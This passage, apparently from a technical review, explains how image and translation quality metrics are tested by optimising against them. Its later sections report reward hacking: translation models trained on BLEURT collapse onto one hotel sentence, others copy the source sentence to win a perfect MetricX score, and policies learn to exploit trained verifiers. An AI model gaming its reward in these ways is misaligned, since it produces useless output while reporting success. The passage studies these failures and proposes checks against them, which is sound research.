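$$y(t) = (1-t)\,y^* + t\,x, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If the score improves from the very first step, $y^*$ wasn't a local optimum, and a longer run or a different step size should help. If the score gets worse before it gets better, that route has a barrier. This is consistent with a local optimum but doesn't prove one, since another route may avoid the barrier. If the score is perfect all the way along, every blend is an optimum, as in the two-pixel example, where every blend of (0, 30) and (15, 15) averages 15.

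Repeating the search from several noise images is also cheap. Different final images with equally perfect scores are direct evidence of a non-unique optimum.

Ding and colleagues' figures label each recovered image with the name of its metric but not its final score. A reader can see that a metric failed but not whether the search got stuck. For GMSD, GTI-CNN and a few others, the metric's design explains the failure. Anyone who publishes a new recovery test should print the starting score, the final score and the reference's own score beside each image.

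### Step size, stopping and inspection

The description of the original test mentions gradient-based solvers but gives no step size or stopping rule, and both can change the result. The score jumps around if the steps are too large, and an unfinished search can look stuck if they are too small. Suitable settings also vary by metric. In their later training experiment, Ding and colleagues had to use smaller steps and cap the gradient size for FSIM and VSI, which otherwise had difficulty converging.

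In *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025) used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts each pixel's step according to its recent gradients, with a learning rate between 0.1 and 1 depending on the metric. When a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign and a similar size, Adam moves the pixel by about the learning rate at each step. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that is 200 levels from its target therefore needs about 200 steps at a rate of 1 and about 2,000 at a rate of 0.1. If both searches were limited to 500 steps, the one at a rate of 1 would finish, but the one at 0.1 would get only about a quarter of the way.

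The safest stopping rule is to continue until the score levels off, then try again with smaller steps to see whether the score moves. Saving images along the way is easy and lets the tester see whether the picture was still improving when the score was nearly flat.

Someone then has to inspect the result. A numerical distance to the reference can supplement this inspection but not replace it, because a harmless change in texture can produce a large distance and an ugly artefact a small one. The viewer should compare the final image with both the reference and the starting image, at full size, and check flat areas such as sky as well as edges and texture. Each of Ding and colleagues' figures shows the recovery of one photograph, but a tester who wants to rely on a pass should use several, since a picture with no sky can't reveal a problem with skies.

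### The recovery test on VMAF

Kuznetsov and colleagues applied the test to VMAF, a metric widely used in the video industry. VMAF is a trained model that combines several simpler measures, so it belongs to the fusion family that Ding and colleagues had left out. Its components are VIF at four scales, a wavelet-based measure of lost detail called ADM, and a measure of motion, which they set to zero for still images. Kuznetsov and colleagues optimised VMAF, ADM and each scale of VIF separately, using only the brightness channel and starting from either uniform noise or a compressed copy.

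They stopped each search when VMAF reached 100, or when VIF or ADM reached 1, because they wanted to recover the original without enhancing it. They then repeated the searches from noise without this limit, until the score stopped rising.

| Score optimised | From noise, stopped at 100 or 1 | From noise, run until the score levelled off | From a compressed copy, stopped at 100 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
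| VIF, finest scale | Close to the reference, but some areas are still noise | Obvious noise gone, at a score of about 1.6 | Lost detail restored, fine noise added |
| VIF, coarser scales | Blurrier at each coarser scale | Score reaches 1.632 at the coarsest scale | Not recovered, new artefacts |
| ADM | Almost nothing recovered | Still extremely poor | Not recovered, new artefacts |
| VMAF | Very poor, at a score of 100.00 | Noticeably better, at a score of 304.93 | Not recovered, new artefacts |

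Kuznetsov and colleagues consider these results consistent with the earlier study, where they judge that VIF's recovery was more or less successful apart from the sky. They attribute VMAF's failure partly to ADM. This is plausible, because VIF alone came fairly close and the images from VMAF contained both components' artefacts. They say VIF added fine noise to the compressed copy because it smooths the image before comparing it, which can make a noisy version and a clean one look the same.

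Kuznetsov and colleagues note that VMAF gives two identical still images a score of about 97.4, not 100. The search's stopping value was therefore above the reference's own score, and the very poor image that reached 100 scored higher than the original photograph. Because the reference isn't VMAF's optimum, even a perfect optimiser wouldn't return it, so this result is not a case of a stuck search or a tie.

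The longer run confirms that 100 was an arbitrary place to stop. The score tripled and the picture improved, though it still differed visibly from the reference. People would rank the original first, the converged image (which scored 304.93) second and the image that scored 100 last, while VMAF ranks the original last. Kuznetsov and colleagues also compared the images' power spectra, which measure how much brightness varies at coarse and fine scales. The image that scored 100 had far too much variation at middle and fine scales, while the converged image's spectrum was much closer to the original's.

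In another experiment in the same paper, Kuznetsov and colleagues started from the reference itself and maximised VMAF while limiting how much each pixel could change. High-quality images normally score between 85 and 95. With a limit of two brightness levels, the score of their example image rose to 112.5 and the change was hardly visible. They also tried limiting the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses mean squared error in decibels and is higher for smaller errors. At 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 levels per pixel, VMAF reached 134.1.

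The tester can quickly extend the recovery test by also starting a search from the reference. If the search can raise the score by moving away, the reference isn't an optimum, and the tester learns this without having to recover an image from noise. If the search stays at the reference, the result is less informative, because a distant image may still score as well or better.

A score above the reference's can be correct, as it was for the contrast-stretched photograph on VIF. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (2025) lists CKDN and A-FINE as other metrics that allow a test image to surpass its reference. But the image that scored 100 on VMAF clearly wasn't better than the original.

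### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the search recovers the reference image when the metric has access to it and the pixels can take any value. Mean squared error passes trivially, although it is a poor guide to perceived quality. The test examines the best scores, but metrics are mostly used on imperfect images, which score worse.

Ding and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between metrics' scores and human ratings of the output of real image-processing methods. The table shows some of these correlations beside the recovery results. PSNR replaces mean squared error because the two rank altered versions of the same photograph identically.

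| Metric | Recovery test | Denoised images | Deblurred images | Enlarged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Recovers the reference | 0.183 | 0.803 | 0.360 |
| NLPD | Recovers the reference | 0.151 | 0.853 | 0.591 |
| MS-SSIM | Recovers the reference | 0.246 | 0.898 | 0.717 |
| DISTS | Recovers the reference | 0.636 | 0.941 | 0.809 |
| LPIPS | Recovers most structure | 0.457 | 0.867 | 0.669 |
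| GMSD | Fails from noise | 0.389 | 0.918 | 0.765 |
| PieAPP | Makes the JPEG copy worse | 0.629 | 0.786 | 0.849 |

On the enlarged images, PieAPP agreed with people better than the other 12 metrics in the comparison, even though optimising it damages a picture. NLPD recovers the reference, but it agreed with people least of these seven on denoised images. DISTS does well at both recovering the reference and agreeing with people, so a metric can do both, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

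A search can also probe images away from the reference. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) describes an experiment that minimises a metric while holding PSNR fixed. After each step, the procedure moves the image back to the required distance from the reference, so the search can never recover the reference. The result is the image with the best metric score that the search could find at a given mean squared error. At a PSNR of 10 decibels, the typical pixel error is about 81 levels out of 255, and at 25 decibels it is about 14.

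When the search used IEM, the metric the paper introduces, it produced images that kept the reference's overall structure even at very low PSNR. The other metrics, including DISTS, produced unnatural artefacts, in some cases even at a PSNR of 25 decibels. DISTS had recovered the reference in the free search, so this test revealed a weakness that the recovery test couldn't. IEM's developers made the comparison, and it relies on visual judgment, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

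In some tasks, no search can reach the reference. *HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies holographic displays, which form images by shaping laser light. The search adjusts the pattern on the device that shapes the light, but interference always leaves some grainy speckle in the image. No pattern reproduces the reference exactly, so an imperfect score no longer implies that the search got stuck.

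Chen and colleagues could still use the earlier check against a known good output. Optimising a metric called CVVDP gave an image that scored more than one unit higher on CVVDP's scale than an image optimised for HoOPOE, their new metric. Yet the HoOPOE image looked better. Since the worse-looking image had the higher CVVDP score, a failure to find high scores can't explain the bad result. Different starting points did lead to different local optima, but with similarly low losses. They conclude that the main fault is CVVDP's inaccuracy on images unlike those used to calibrate it.

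A metric that fails the free search may still be useful in a narrower one. Ding and colleagues suggest that such metrics can monitor quality or tune the settings of an image-processing method if the range of possible images is small and well controlled. For example, someone using GMSD to choose among ten compression settings has only ten images to compare and can look at all of them.

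## Comparing metrics with each other and training systems on them

The recovery test examines one metric near its best score, but developers usually have to choose among several metrics and then use the chosen one on images that will never match a reference exactly. Maximum differentiation helps them choose by testing two metrics against each other, and it needs only a few human judgments. Training an image-processing network on each metric takes far more work, but it shows what kind of images each metric leads to.

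### Pushing one metric while holding another

Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced maximum differentiation competition in 2008. (Papers often shorten this to MAD, which is also the name of an unrelated metric, Most Apparent Distortion.) The tester makes one metric the defender and another the attacker, then searches for two images that have the same score on the defender but scores as far apart as possible on the attacker. If people see a clear difference in quality between the two images, the defender has failed. The metrics then swap roles.

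The two-pixel example from earlier shows how to read the results. The reference is (15, 15), repeated across the picture to make a plain dark grey. The two metrics are mean squared error and the squared difference between the averages. With mean squared error held at 25, the averaging metric's best image is (20, 10), which is striped and scores a perfect 0. Its worst is (20, 20), which is plain but slightly too bright and scores 25. Most viewers would presumably prefer the plain image, so both metrics have failed, because mean squared error scored the images equally and the averaging metric put them in the wrong order.

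After the swap, the search holds the averaging metric at 25 and finds (20, 20) and (40, 0), which have mean squared errors of 25 and 425. Viewers would presumably prefer the plain image again, and this time it has the lower mean squared error. Mean squared error therefore wins the contest, although the contest has also exposed a fault in it.

For real images the search uses gradients. Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, describe the steps. The tester adds noise to the reference and makes two copies of the result. At each step, the solver computes the gradients of the attacker $a$ and the defender $d$, then removes the part of the attacker's gradient that would change the defender's score:

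$$g_\perp = \nabla a - \frac{\nabla a \cdot \nabla d}{\nabla d \cdot \nabla d}\,\nabla d$$

One copy moves along $g_\perp$ and the other moves in the opposite direction. The defender's score stays almost constant, but images with equal scores usually lie on a curved surface, so each straight step ends slightly off the surface and the solver has to correct the error. This is easy when the defender is PSNR, because images with equal PSNR lie on a sphere around the reference. For example, a sideways step of 1 at a distance of 10 gives a new distance of $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, and the solver scales down the difference from the reference until the distance is 10 again.

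People then choose the better image in each pair. Duanmu and colleagues argue that this uses people's time efficiently, since nobody can check a metric on every possible image but a single counterexample can disprove it. With two metrics that each take both roles, ten references and two noise levels give only 40 pairs. The tester needs more than one noise level because each contest explores only images that the defender scores the same as the starting image.

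If people see no difference between the images, the result is harder to interpret, because the attacker may be sensitive to something viewers don't notice or the search may have stopped early. A small gap between the attacker's two final scores suggests a weak search.

Severo and colleagues used the method to compare LPIPS with their own metric, LASI. For each pixel, LASI finds the weights that best predict the pixel's value from its neighbours, then compares the two images' weights. It needs no training data. In all six categories of a standard set of human choices, LASI's agreement with people was within three percentage points of that of LPIPS's network features without training on human ratings. Yet each metric exposed failures in the other. LASI's artefacts resembled the pattern of neighbouring pixels it uses, while LPIPS's were smoother. They suggest combining the two metrics. They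 judged the images by eye and didn't collect votes.

### The information-estimation metric against PSNR

The fixed-PSNR experiment on IEM, the 2025 information-estimation metric, was also a maximum differentiation contest. IEM adds noise of various strengths to both images, denoises them with a network and compares the network's errors. The basic version uses no human ratings, and *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* proves that its distance is zero only for identical images.

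PSNR was the defender throughout, so the contest mainly compares the attackers. A good attacker's best image should look good and its worst should look bad. IEM's best images kept the picture's structure, and the search for its worst images showed that it is most sensitive to unstructured noise. This sensitivity fits IEM's design, because such noise makes an image much less like the photographs the denoiser was trained on.

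IEM might therefore make a good training objective, but it needs more computation than LPIPS or DISTS because each score requires many denoising passes. Its developers call this perhaps its most important limitation and hope to compute the score in a single pass.

### Choosing pairs from a fixed pool

Gradient searches can produce highly unnatural images, and Ding and colleagues point out that a metric's failure on such an image may have little practical importance. Group maximum differentiation, a version that needs less computation, avoids this problem by choosing images from a fixed pool. The tester scores every image in the pool with both metrics, groups those with nearly equal defender scores, and takes the images with the highest and lowest attacker scores from each group.

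This version needs no gradients, so it also works for a metric that the tester can run but not inspect. *Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age* (Ma and Fang, 2021) describes it as more efficient and controllable than the original. However, it can't find a failure that isn't in the pool. If the pool contains no photographic negatives, for example, the test will miss GMSD's perfect score for them.

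IEM's developers ran a similar search on two standard databases of distorted images. They ranked the altered versions of each reference by IEM and by another metric, then displayed the images with the largest disagreements in rank. VIF, FSIM, PieAPP and LPIPS sometimes gave small distances to images that looked clearly different from the reference. DISTS appeared to favour noise over blur, while IEM appeared to favour blur over noise. Anyone choosing between two metrics can run this kind of search first, since it takes almost no effort.

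The same idea works outside image quality assessment. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies it to image classifiers, using competing classifiers to find the images where at least one of them is most likely to be wrong. People then label only those images instead of a large random sample.

### Eigen-distortions

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino et al., 2017) uses very small changes to an image to compare models of vision with human perception. For each model, it computes which change of a given size should be most noticeable and which least, then checks these predictions against what people see. The two changes are eigenvectors of the model's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's response varies with the image. If the response has equal, independent noise in every feature, this matrix is $J^\top J$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of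 the features with respect to the pixels.

For the averaging metric, $J = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are ½, for brightening both pixels together, and 0, for brightening one while darkening the other. The model therefore predicts that faint stripes are invisible, which a viewer can quickly check.

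Models that fitted a database of human ratings equally well had quite different eigen-distortions, and people's judgments of their severity varied substantially. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) adds that the method uses only the two extremes, so it can't separate models that differ only in between. The method also examines only the immediate surroundings of one image, so it can quickly find unwanted invariances there but can't replace a search that goes further from the image.

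### Training 44 networks

In the recovery test, the solver has access to the reference while it adjusts the pixels. A trained network produces its output from a damaged image alone, and the reference is used only to compute the training loss. Ding and colleagues trained such networks on 11 metrics: mean absolute error (MAE, the average absolute difference between pixels), MS-SSIM, VIF, CW-SSIM, MAD, FSIM, GMSD, VSI, NLPD, LPIPS and DISTS.

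They trained 44 networks, one for each combination of metric and task. The four tasks were removing strong noise, undoing motion blur, enlarging an image to four times its width and height, and compressing it to at most 0.25 bits per pixel. Each network was trained first on MAE and then on its own metric, because CW-SSIM, MAD, FSIM, GMSD and VSI are sensitive to the starting point. This makes the test less demanding than recovery from noise, since each network already produced reasonable pictures before it was trained on its metric.

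The networks processed 20 new images for each of the four tasks. Comparing every two of the 11 results for an image gives 55 pairs, so there were $55 \times 4 \times 20 = 4{,}400$ pairs in total. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 judged the pairs, with the original displayed between the two results. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked. At least five people judged each pair, and Ding and colleagues turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model.

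An experimenter has to know that training worked before attributing a bad picture to the metric. Ding and colleagues checked this by comparing the 11 networks trained for each task. The network trained on a given metric should have the best average score on that metric. Of the 44 networks, 43 passed. The exception was the deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE.

The check only compares the 11 networks with each other, so it could miss a case where all of them fall well short of the best attainable score. But if the GMSD network has the best GMSD score and its pictures still look bad, the simplest explanation, that training failed to optimise GMSD, is unlikely.

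A network should score well on the metric it was trained on, so passing the check isn't evidence of quality. In a smaller experiment, Ding and colleagues retrained an existing deblurring system on DISTS plus a term that rewards realistic images. Its average DISTS distance fell from 0.22 to 0.18, but this mainly confirms that the training worked. The independent evidence of better pictures was two examples that looked sharper.

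### What people preferred

MS-SSIM and MAE gave the best denoised images. DISTS and LPIPS did best at deblurring, enlargement and compression, and DISTS was significantly better than LPIPS at enlargement. Many of the other metrics did worse than MAE, the simplest of the 11. MS-SSIM had no statistically significant advantage over MAE in any of the four tasks, even though it predicts the ratings in standard databases far better than MAE does.

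Ding and colleagues also compared each metric's ranking of the 11 networks with people's ranking. LPIPS had rank correlations of 0.709 for denoising, 0.855 for deblurring, and 0.782 for both enlargement and compression. DISTS had correlations of 0.346 for denoising, 0.891 for deblurring, 0.782 for enlargement and 0.855 for compression. No other metric exceeded 0.6 on any task. With only 11 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level.

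A single spurious optimum can greatly reduce this correlation. Suppose a metric ranks ten networks in the same order as people do, but puts its own network first when people put it last. Its own network is then ten places out and the other ten are each one place out, so the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\,(10^2 + 10 \times 1^2)}{11\,(11^2 - 1)} = 0.5$$

The metric would be perfect on images from systems trained on something else, so only a database that includes images from systems trained on the metric could reveal its fault.

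The next table compares the metrics' performance on TID2013, a standard database of 3,000 distorted images, with their performance on the networks' outputs. The last four columns give the average share of human votes that agreed with the metric's choice between two outputs. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Metric | Rank correlation with TID2013 ratings | Denoising | Deblurring | Enlargement | Compression |
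|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| FSIM | 0.851 | 0.522 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.704 | 0.833 |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 0.417 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 0.567 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
| NLPD | 0.808 | 0.622 | 0.514 | 0.629 | 0.652 |
| MAD | 0.740 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.651 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.584 | 0.496 |
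| LPIPS | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| VIF | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.607 | 0.655 | 0.540 |

VSI and FSIM have the highest correlations with the database ratings but perform close to chance on the networks' outputs. GMSD is worse than chance on three of the four tasks. LPIPS ranks second from last on the database and at or near the top everywhere else. The first column would have been a poor basis for choosing a training objective.

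### The artefacts each metric produced

The pictures went wrong in characteristic ways, and Ding and colleagues could often trace the fault to the metric's design.

| Training metric | Typical fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur and lost texture | When several originals are possible, something like their average scores best |
| CW-SSIM | Blur, with repeating patterns in compressed images | No specific cause given |
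| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ringing (ripples beside edges) | Heavy reliance on the size of local gradients |
| GMSD | Dark denoised images | No information about brightness |
| MAD | White dots | Too few statistics to describe natural structure |
| VIF | Exaggerated contrast | Normalisation that uses only the reference's statistics |
| NLPD | A red tint in compressed images | A greyscale design applied to each colour channel separately |
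| LPIPS, DISTS | Leftover noise in smooth areas | Noise that resembles plausible texture |

Some of these faults don't appear in the standard rating databases. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the faults may also depend on the network's design, its starting point and the training method. Another network trained on MAD might not produce white dots, but MAD would still give a good score to any distortion that matches its statistics.

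### Why recovery didn't predict the training results

MS-SSIM recovers the reference, but it was a weaker training objective than this suggests, because a damaged image may have several possible originals and a network can't determine which one is correct. Suppose the original's two pixel values were either (30, 0) or (0, 30), with equal probability. If the network outputs a flat (15, 15), its mean squared error is 225 in either case. If it outputs (30, 0), the error is 0 half the time and 900 otherwise, which averages 450. Training on mean squared error therefore favours the flat grey, although neither original was flat.

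Another metric might compare only the average of the two pixels and the size of the gap between them. Both striped images, (30, 0) and (0, 30), get a perfect score whichever is the reference, and the flat image doesn't, so training favours stripes. This metric isn't injective, and it can fail the recovery test because optimising it may produce (0, 30) when the reference is (30, 0). It would still be the better training objective for a picture of fine texture.

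DISTS has a unique optimum and tolerates rearranged texture. LPIPS recovers the reference imperfectly, but it was among the best metrics in three tasks. Starting from a network trained on MAE may have helped, because optimising LPIPS then meant improving a reasonable picture rather than building one from noise.

GMSD had failed the recovery test when started from noise, and networks trained on it produced the ringing and dark images described above, so the test result was an accurate sign of problems in training. Ding and colleagues trained no networks on the metrics they removed, so it isn't known whether the test was as accurate for those. One of them, PieAPP, was good at assessing the other networks' outputs, agreeing with 62.5% to 82.2% of votes, depending on the task.

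Ma and Fang point out that many metrics can give a perfect score to an image other than the reference. They call this an embarrassing and common design flaw, and take it as strong evidence that such metrics are unsuitable for optimisation. GMSD's results support this view. But a unique optimum isn't enough, since MS-SSIM has one and did no better than MAE. How a metric ranks imperfect images matters at least as much when the network can't reproduce the reference.

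### When the training experiment is worth its cost

Training the 44 networks took about 1,000 hours on a single graphics card, or roughly 23 hours each, and the viewers made at least 22,000 choices. Most testers don't need an experiment of this size. To compare two candidate metrics with MAE on one task, a tester could train three networks in about 70 hours. Twenty test images would give 60 pairs, or 300 choices if five people judge every pair. The own-metric check would be weaker with only three networks, so the tester should also see whether each loss has levelled off.

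A training comparison is worth doing before anyone trains a product on a new metric. If the metric will only rank finished images, a contest on a fixed pool of those images is usually enough. Any training comparison should include MAE, because a complicated metric that can't beat it isn't worth the extra computing.

### Preprocessing that raised scores in 2022

A system can also improve a metric's score by altering an image before compression. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained networks to do this for DISTS, LPIPS, HaarPSI (which compares local wavelet patterns) and VIF. Each network altered the image before JPEG compression, and the metric then compared the compressed result with the original. Training adjusted the network to improve that score. With only 32,707 weights, the networks were small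 enough to add to a real compression program.

Siniukov and colleagues then asked 531 people to choose between images compressed with and without preprocessing.

| Metric | Largest reported score gain | Preprocessed image chosen by the metric | Preprocessed image chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 34.5% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 36.8% | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| HaarPSI | 22.6% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
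| VIF | 98.0% | 76.3% | 1.3% |

The largest gains came from a differentiable imitation of JPEG that the researchers used for training. With ordinary JPEG at a low quality setting, the average gains were smaller, at 6.3% for DISTS, 18.9% for LPIPS, 2.0% for HaarPSI and 20.4% for VIF. Even these gains could change how compression programs rank in a benchmark. The AV1 video format's software already had an option to tune its output for VMAF, and its developers reported that with preprocessing it needed 37.9% less data for the same VMAF score.

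In 2025 researchers found similar weaknesses, including the DISTS artefacts and inflated VMAF scores described earlier. VMAF NEG, a version of VMAF meant to resist this kind of manipulation, withstood one preprocessing method, but an earlier study by Siniukov and others found that another method could raise its score.

A second metric can sometimes expose the manipulation. When preprocessing raised one metric's score, most of the others fell, and PSNR and SSIM were the most reliable warning signs. DISTS didn't react to preprocessing aimed at LPIPS, possibly because the two have similar designs, so a tester should choose a detector that works differently from the metric under suspicion. Siniukov and colleagues also suggest that preprocessing could improve every metric at once, in which case comparing metrics wouldn't expose the manipulation and the tester would have to rely on human viewers.

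## Changing one condition at a time: text with a reference, images without one

Unlike full-reference image metrics, language reward models score text and usually have no reference to compare it with. Machine translation shows what happens when the output is text but human translations are available as references. Image generation shows the effect of removing only the reference, since the outputs are still images.

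### Training translators on six metrics

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to maximise six metrics. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. BERTScore matches words by how similar their representations are in a language model, so a synonym can count. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given another. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

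A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't change slightly, so the gradient search from the image test doesn't carry over directly. Yan and colleagues adjusted the translation model instead. Each model first learned to reproduce human translations, and then learned to please one metric through minimum risk training. For a source sentence $x$ with reference $y$, the model produced 12 candidate translations, and training reduced

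$$\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

where $P(\hat y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for a candidate and $\Delta$ is a penalty that grows as the metric's score falls. The model can lower this sum by moving probability towards candidates that score well.

They did this for translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. The table gives results for English to German. Each row describes the model at the step where the metric it was trained on peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

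| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET | Steps to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% | 550 |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% | 400 |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107.5% | −435.0% | 5,750 |
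| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −176.8% | −574.4% | 1,950 |

The BLEU score of zero means that the output after BLEURT training had almost nothing in common with the human translations. From the second column alone, BLEURT training looks about as successful as COMET training.

### Universal translations

Yan and colleagues read the output of the BLEURT-trained model and found the same German sentence 689 times. In clumsy German with an invented word, it says that a hotel was well located and its staff were obliging. The second most common output, which appeared 386 times, differed only in one capital letter. Together, the two make up 36% of the outputs for the 3,003-sentence test set.

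They call such a sentence a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. The hotel sentence scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

A distance based on injective features can't fail this way at its best score, because only an output identical to the reference gets a distance of zero. BLEURT instead predicts a rating from the translation and the reference, and its design doesn't guarantee that the rating depends on the reference for every possible translation.

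A simplified score shows how such a flaw can go unnoticed:

$$s(r,y) = a(y) + b(r,y)$$

Here $a$ depends on the translation alone and $b$ on how well it matches the reference $r$. Suppose that $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.5 for all ordinary translations, while $b$ runs from 0 for a bad match to 0.4 for a perfect one. Differences in $b$ then decide most rankings, and the metric agrees well with people. Now suppose that some odd sentence has $a = 0.87$ and $b = 0$. It scores 0.87 against every reference and beats nearly every honest translation. (BLEURT doesn't separate into two such terms, and these numbers are invented.)

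Universal translations are also easy for a model to learn. A universal translation raises the score for every source sentence, so every training example pushes the model towards the same output, which it can produce without using the source. Good translations have to be different for each source sentence.

A quick check would have caught this. The tester scores each output against its own reference, shuffles the references, and scores the outputs again. For a working system, the average score should drop sharply. If the system always returns the same sentence, the average can't change, because shuffling only puts the same scores in a different order.

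### Where the hotel sentence came from

Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the English–German training data. Minimum risk training can reward a sentence only if it is among the candidates, and a translation model most easily produces sentences that are frequent in its training data. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalise the sentence because of its own training data, which included translation data and a large amount of artificially generated text.

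The frequency of the reviews can't be the whole explanation. German-to-English training used the same corpus, where the reviews are just as common, but training with BLEURT didn't collapse, and the other metrics stayed steady or improved. BLEURT's scores for German text therefore seem to be part of the problem, although the study doesn't isolate their effect.

BARTScore failed differently. When translating from German to English, the model trained on it often just repeated the word "Mallorca!", with one version appearing 141 times. Yan and colleagues think this happened because BARTScore rewards text that is easy to generate, and repetition is very easy. When they used only the probability of the reference given the translation as the score, they found universal suffixes, strings that can be added to the end of a correct translation without lowering its score.

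### The metrics that held up

BERTScore, COMET and UniTE didn't cause a collapse in any of the six directions. This partly supports Gehrmann, who writes that metrics of meaning greatly reduced the reward hacking seen with word-overlap metrics. But BLEURT is also a metric of meaning, and researchers introduced it in 2020, compared it with human ratings and tried it as a reward in 2021, two years before Yan and colleagues published the hotel sentence.

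When Yan and colleagues trained on COMET or UniTE, BLEU fell in every translation direction. They suggest that the models had moved towards translations with the right meaning but different words from the reference, which BLEU would score unfairly low. This is plausible, but they collected no human ratings to confirm it. COMET and UniTE also start from the same pretrained language model, so a rise in one after training on the other is only weak evidence that the translations improved. They cite an earlier study in which COMET was insensitive to errors in numbers and names, and a metric built on the same model might well miss those errors too. They concede that their method can't find a defect that all the metrics share.

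The amount of training also differed, with COMET peaking after 550 steps and BLEURT after 5,750. COMET's score stopped rising before training produced anything like the hotel sentence, which is a good sign, but a search starting from different candidates might still find such a sentence.

### Adding word-level information

Yan and colleagues reasoned that a score for the whole sentence lets a model drift away from the details, so they added word-level information in two ways. One was to keep some of the original training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the human translation:

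$$L = \lambda L_{\mathrm{MRT}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{MRT}}$ is the metric-based loss and $L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the word-by-word loss. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, training on BLEURT no longer made the other metrics collapse, and the metrics trained on human ratings improved.

The other way was to train on BLEURT and BERTScore together, which also worked. Combining BLEURT with COMET worked too, raising COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. COMET scores whole sentences, so this second combination can't have worked by adding word-level detail. More likely, it worked because COMET gives low scores to sentences that BLEURT overrates.

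To check for repeated outputs, they measured the entropy of the output sentences, which reaches its maximum of $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$ bits when all 3,003 sentences are different. The human translations and both combined metrics reached 11.55, while BLEURT alone gave 6.58, the entropy of 96 equally common sentences. A model could pass this check by adding a different name to the same hotel review each time, so the entropy check works best alongside the shuffling check.

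The repair makes a model less likely to produce the hotel sentence, but it does not change BLEURT, which would still give that sentence 0.87 against "123".

### Newer translation metrics

Learned metrics have since become common rewards for language models that translate. *R1-T1* (2025) uses COMET with a reference translation, though it warns that such a continuous reward may make training unstable. *RIVAL* (2025) describes other systems that combine a metric with fixed rules or use a newer version of COMET to reward individual words.

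Many languages have few human translations to use as references. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used MetricX-24, a leading metric that can also judge a translation from the source sentence alone. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In one example, a model was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end −2.05, all nearly perfect on this scale.

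Reinforcement learning made these faults worse. In some language directions, the model ended up repeating the source sentence, which can get a perfect score. Returning the reference is a success in the image test, but copying the source is the most obvious way to cheat a translation metric that compares meanings across languages. Such a metric compares the output only with the source, and an exact copy has the same meaning.

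Liu and colleagues added a reward for covering every source word without adding extra ones. Words copied from the source match perfectly, so this reward encouraged output that mixed two languages. They also gave the lowest possible score to text in the wrong language, but their language detector struggled with mixed text. They therefore added another tool to find and remove the copied parts before scoring. The system did better than earlier models of its size, but only after they had fixed each of these problems.

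### Reference answers for language models

In mathematics and similar tasks, a verifier decides whether a model's answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. A rule-based verifier checks for a match, while a model-based one reads both answers and judges. *VerifyBench* (2025) measured how much the reference helps when language models act as judges. Without it, Llama-4-Scout's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 74.0%, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 61.0% to 55.4%.

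These figures come from a fixed set of answers, with no optimisation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) examined verifiers during training. At each checkpoint, it compared the verifier's reward with GPT-4o's judgment on answers generated for 1,000 training questions. When the verifier had been trained for the job, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgment as the model learned to exploit it. This didn't happen with a rule-based verifier or with a model that hadn't been trained for verification. Simple patterns in an answer could still badly mislead both general-purpose and specially trained models.

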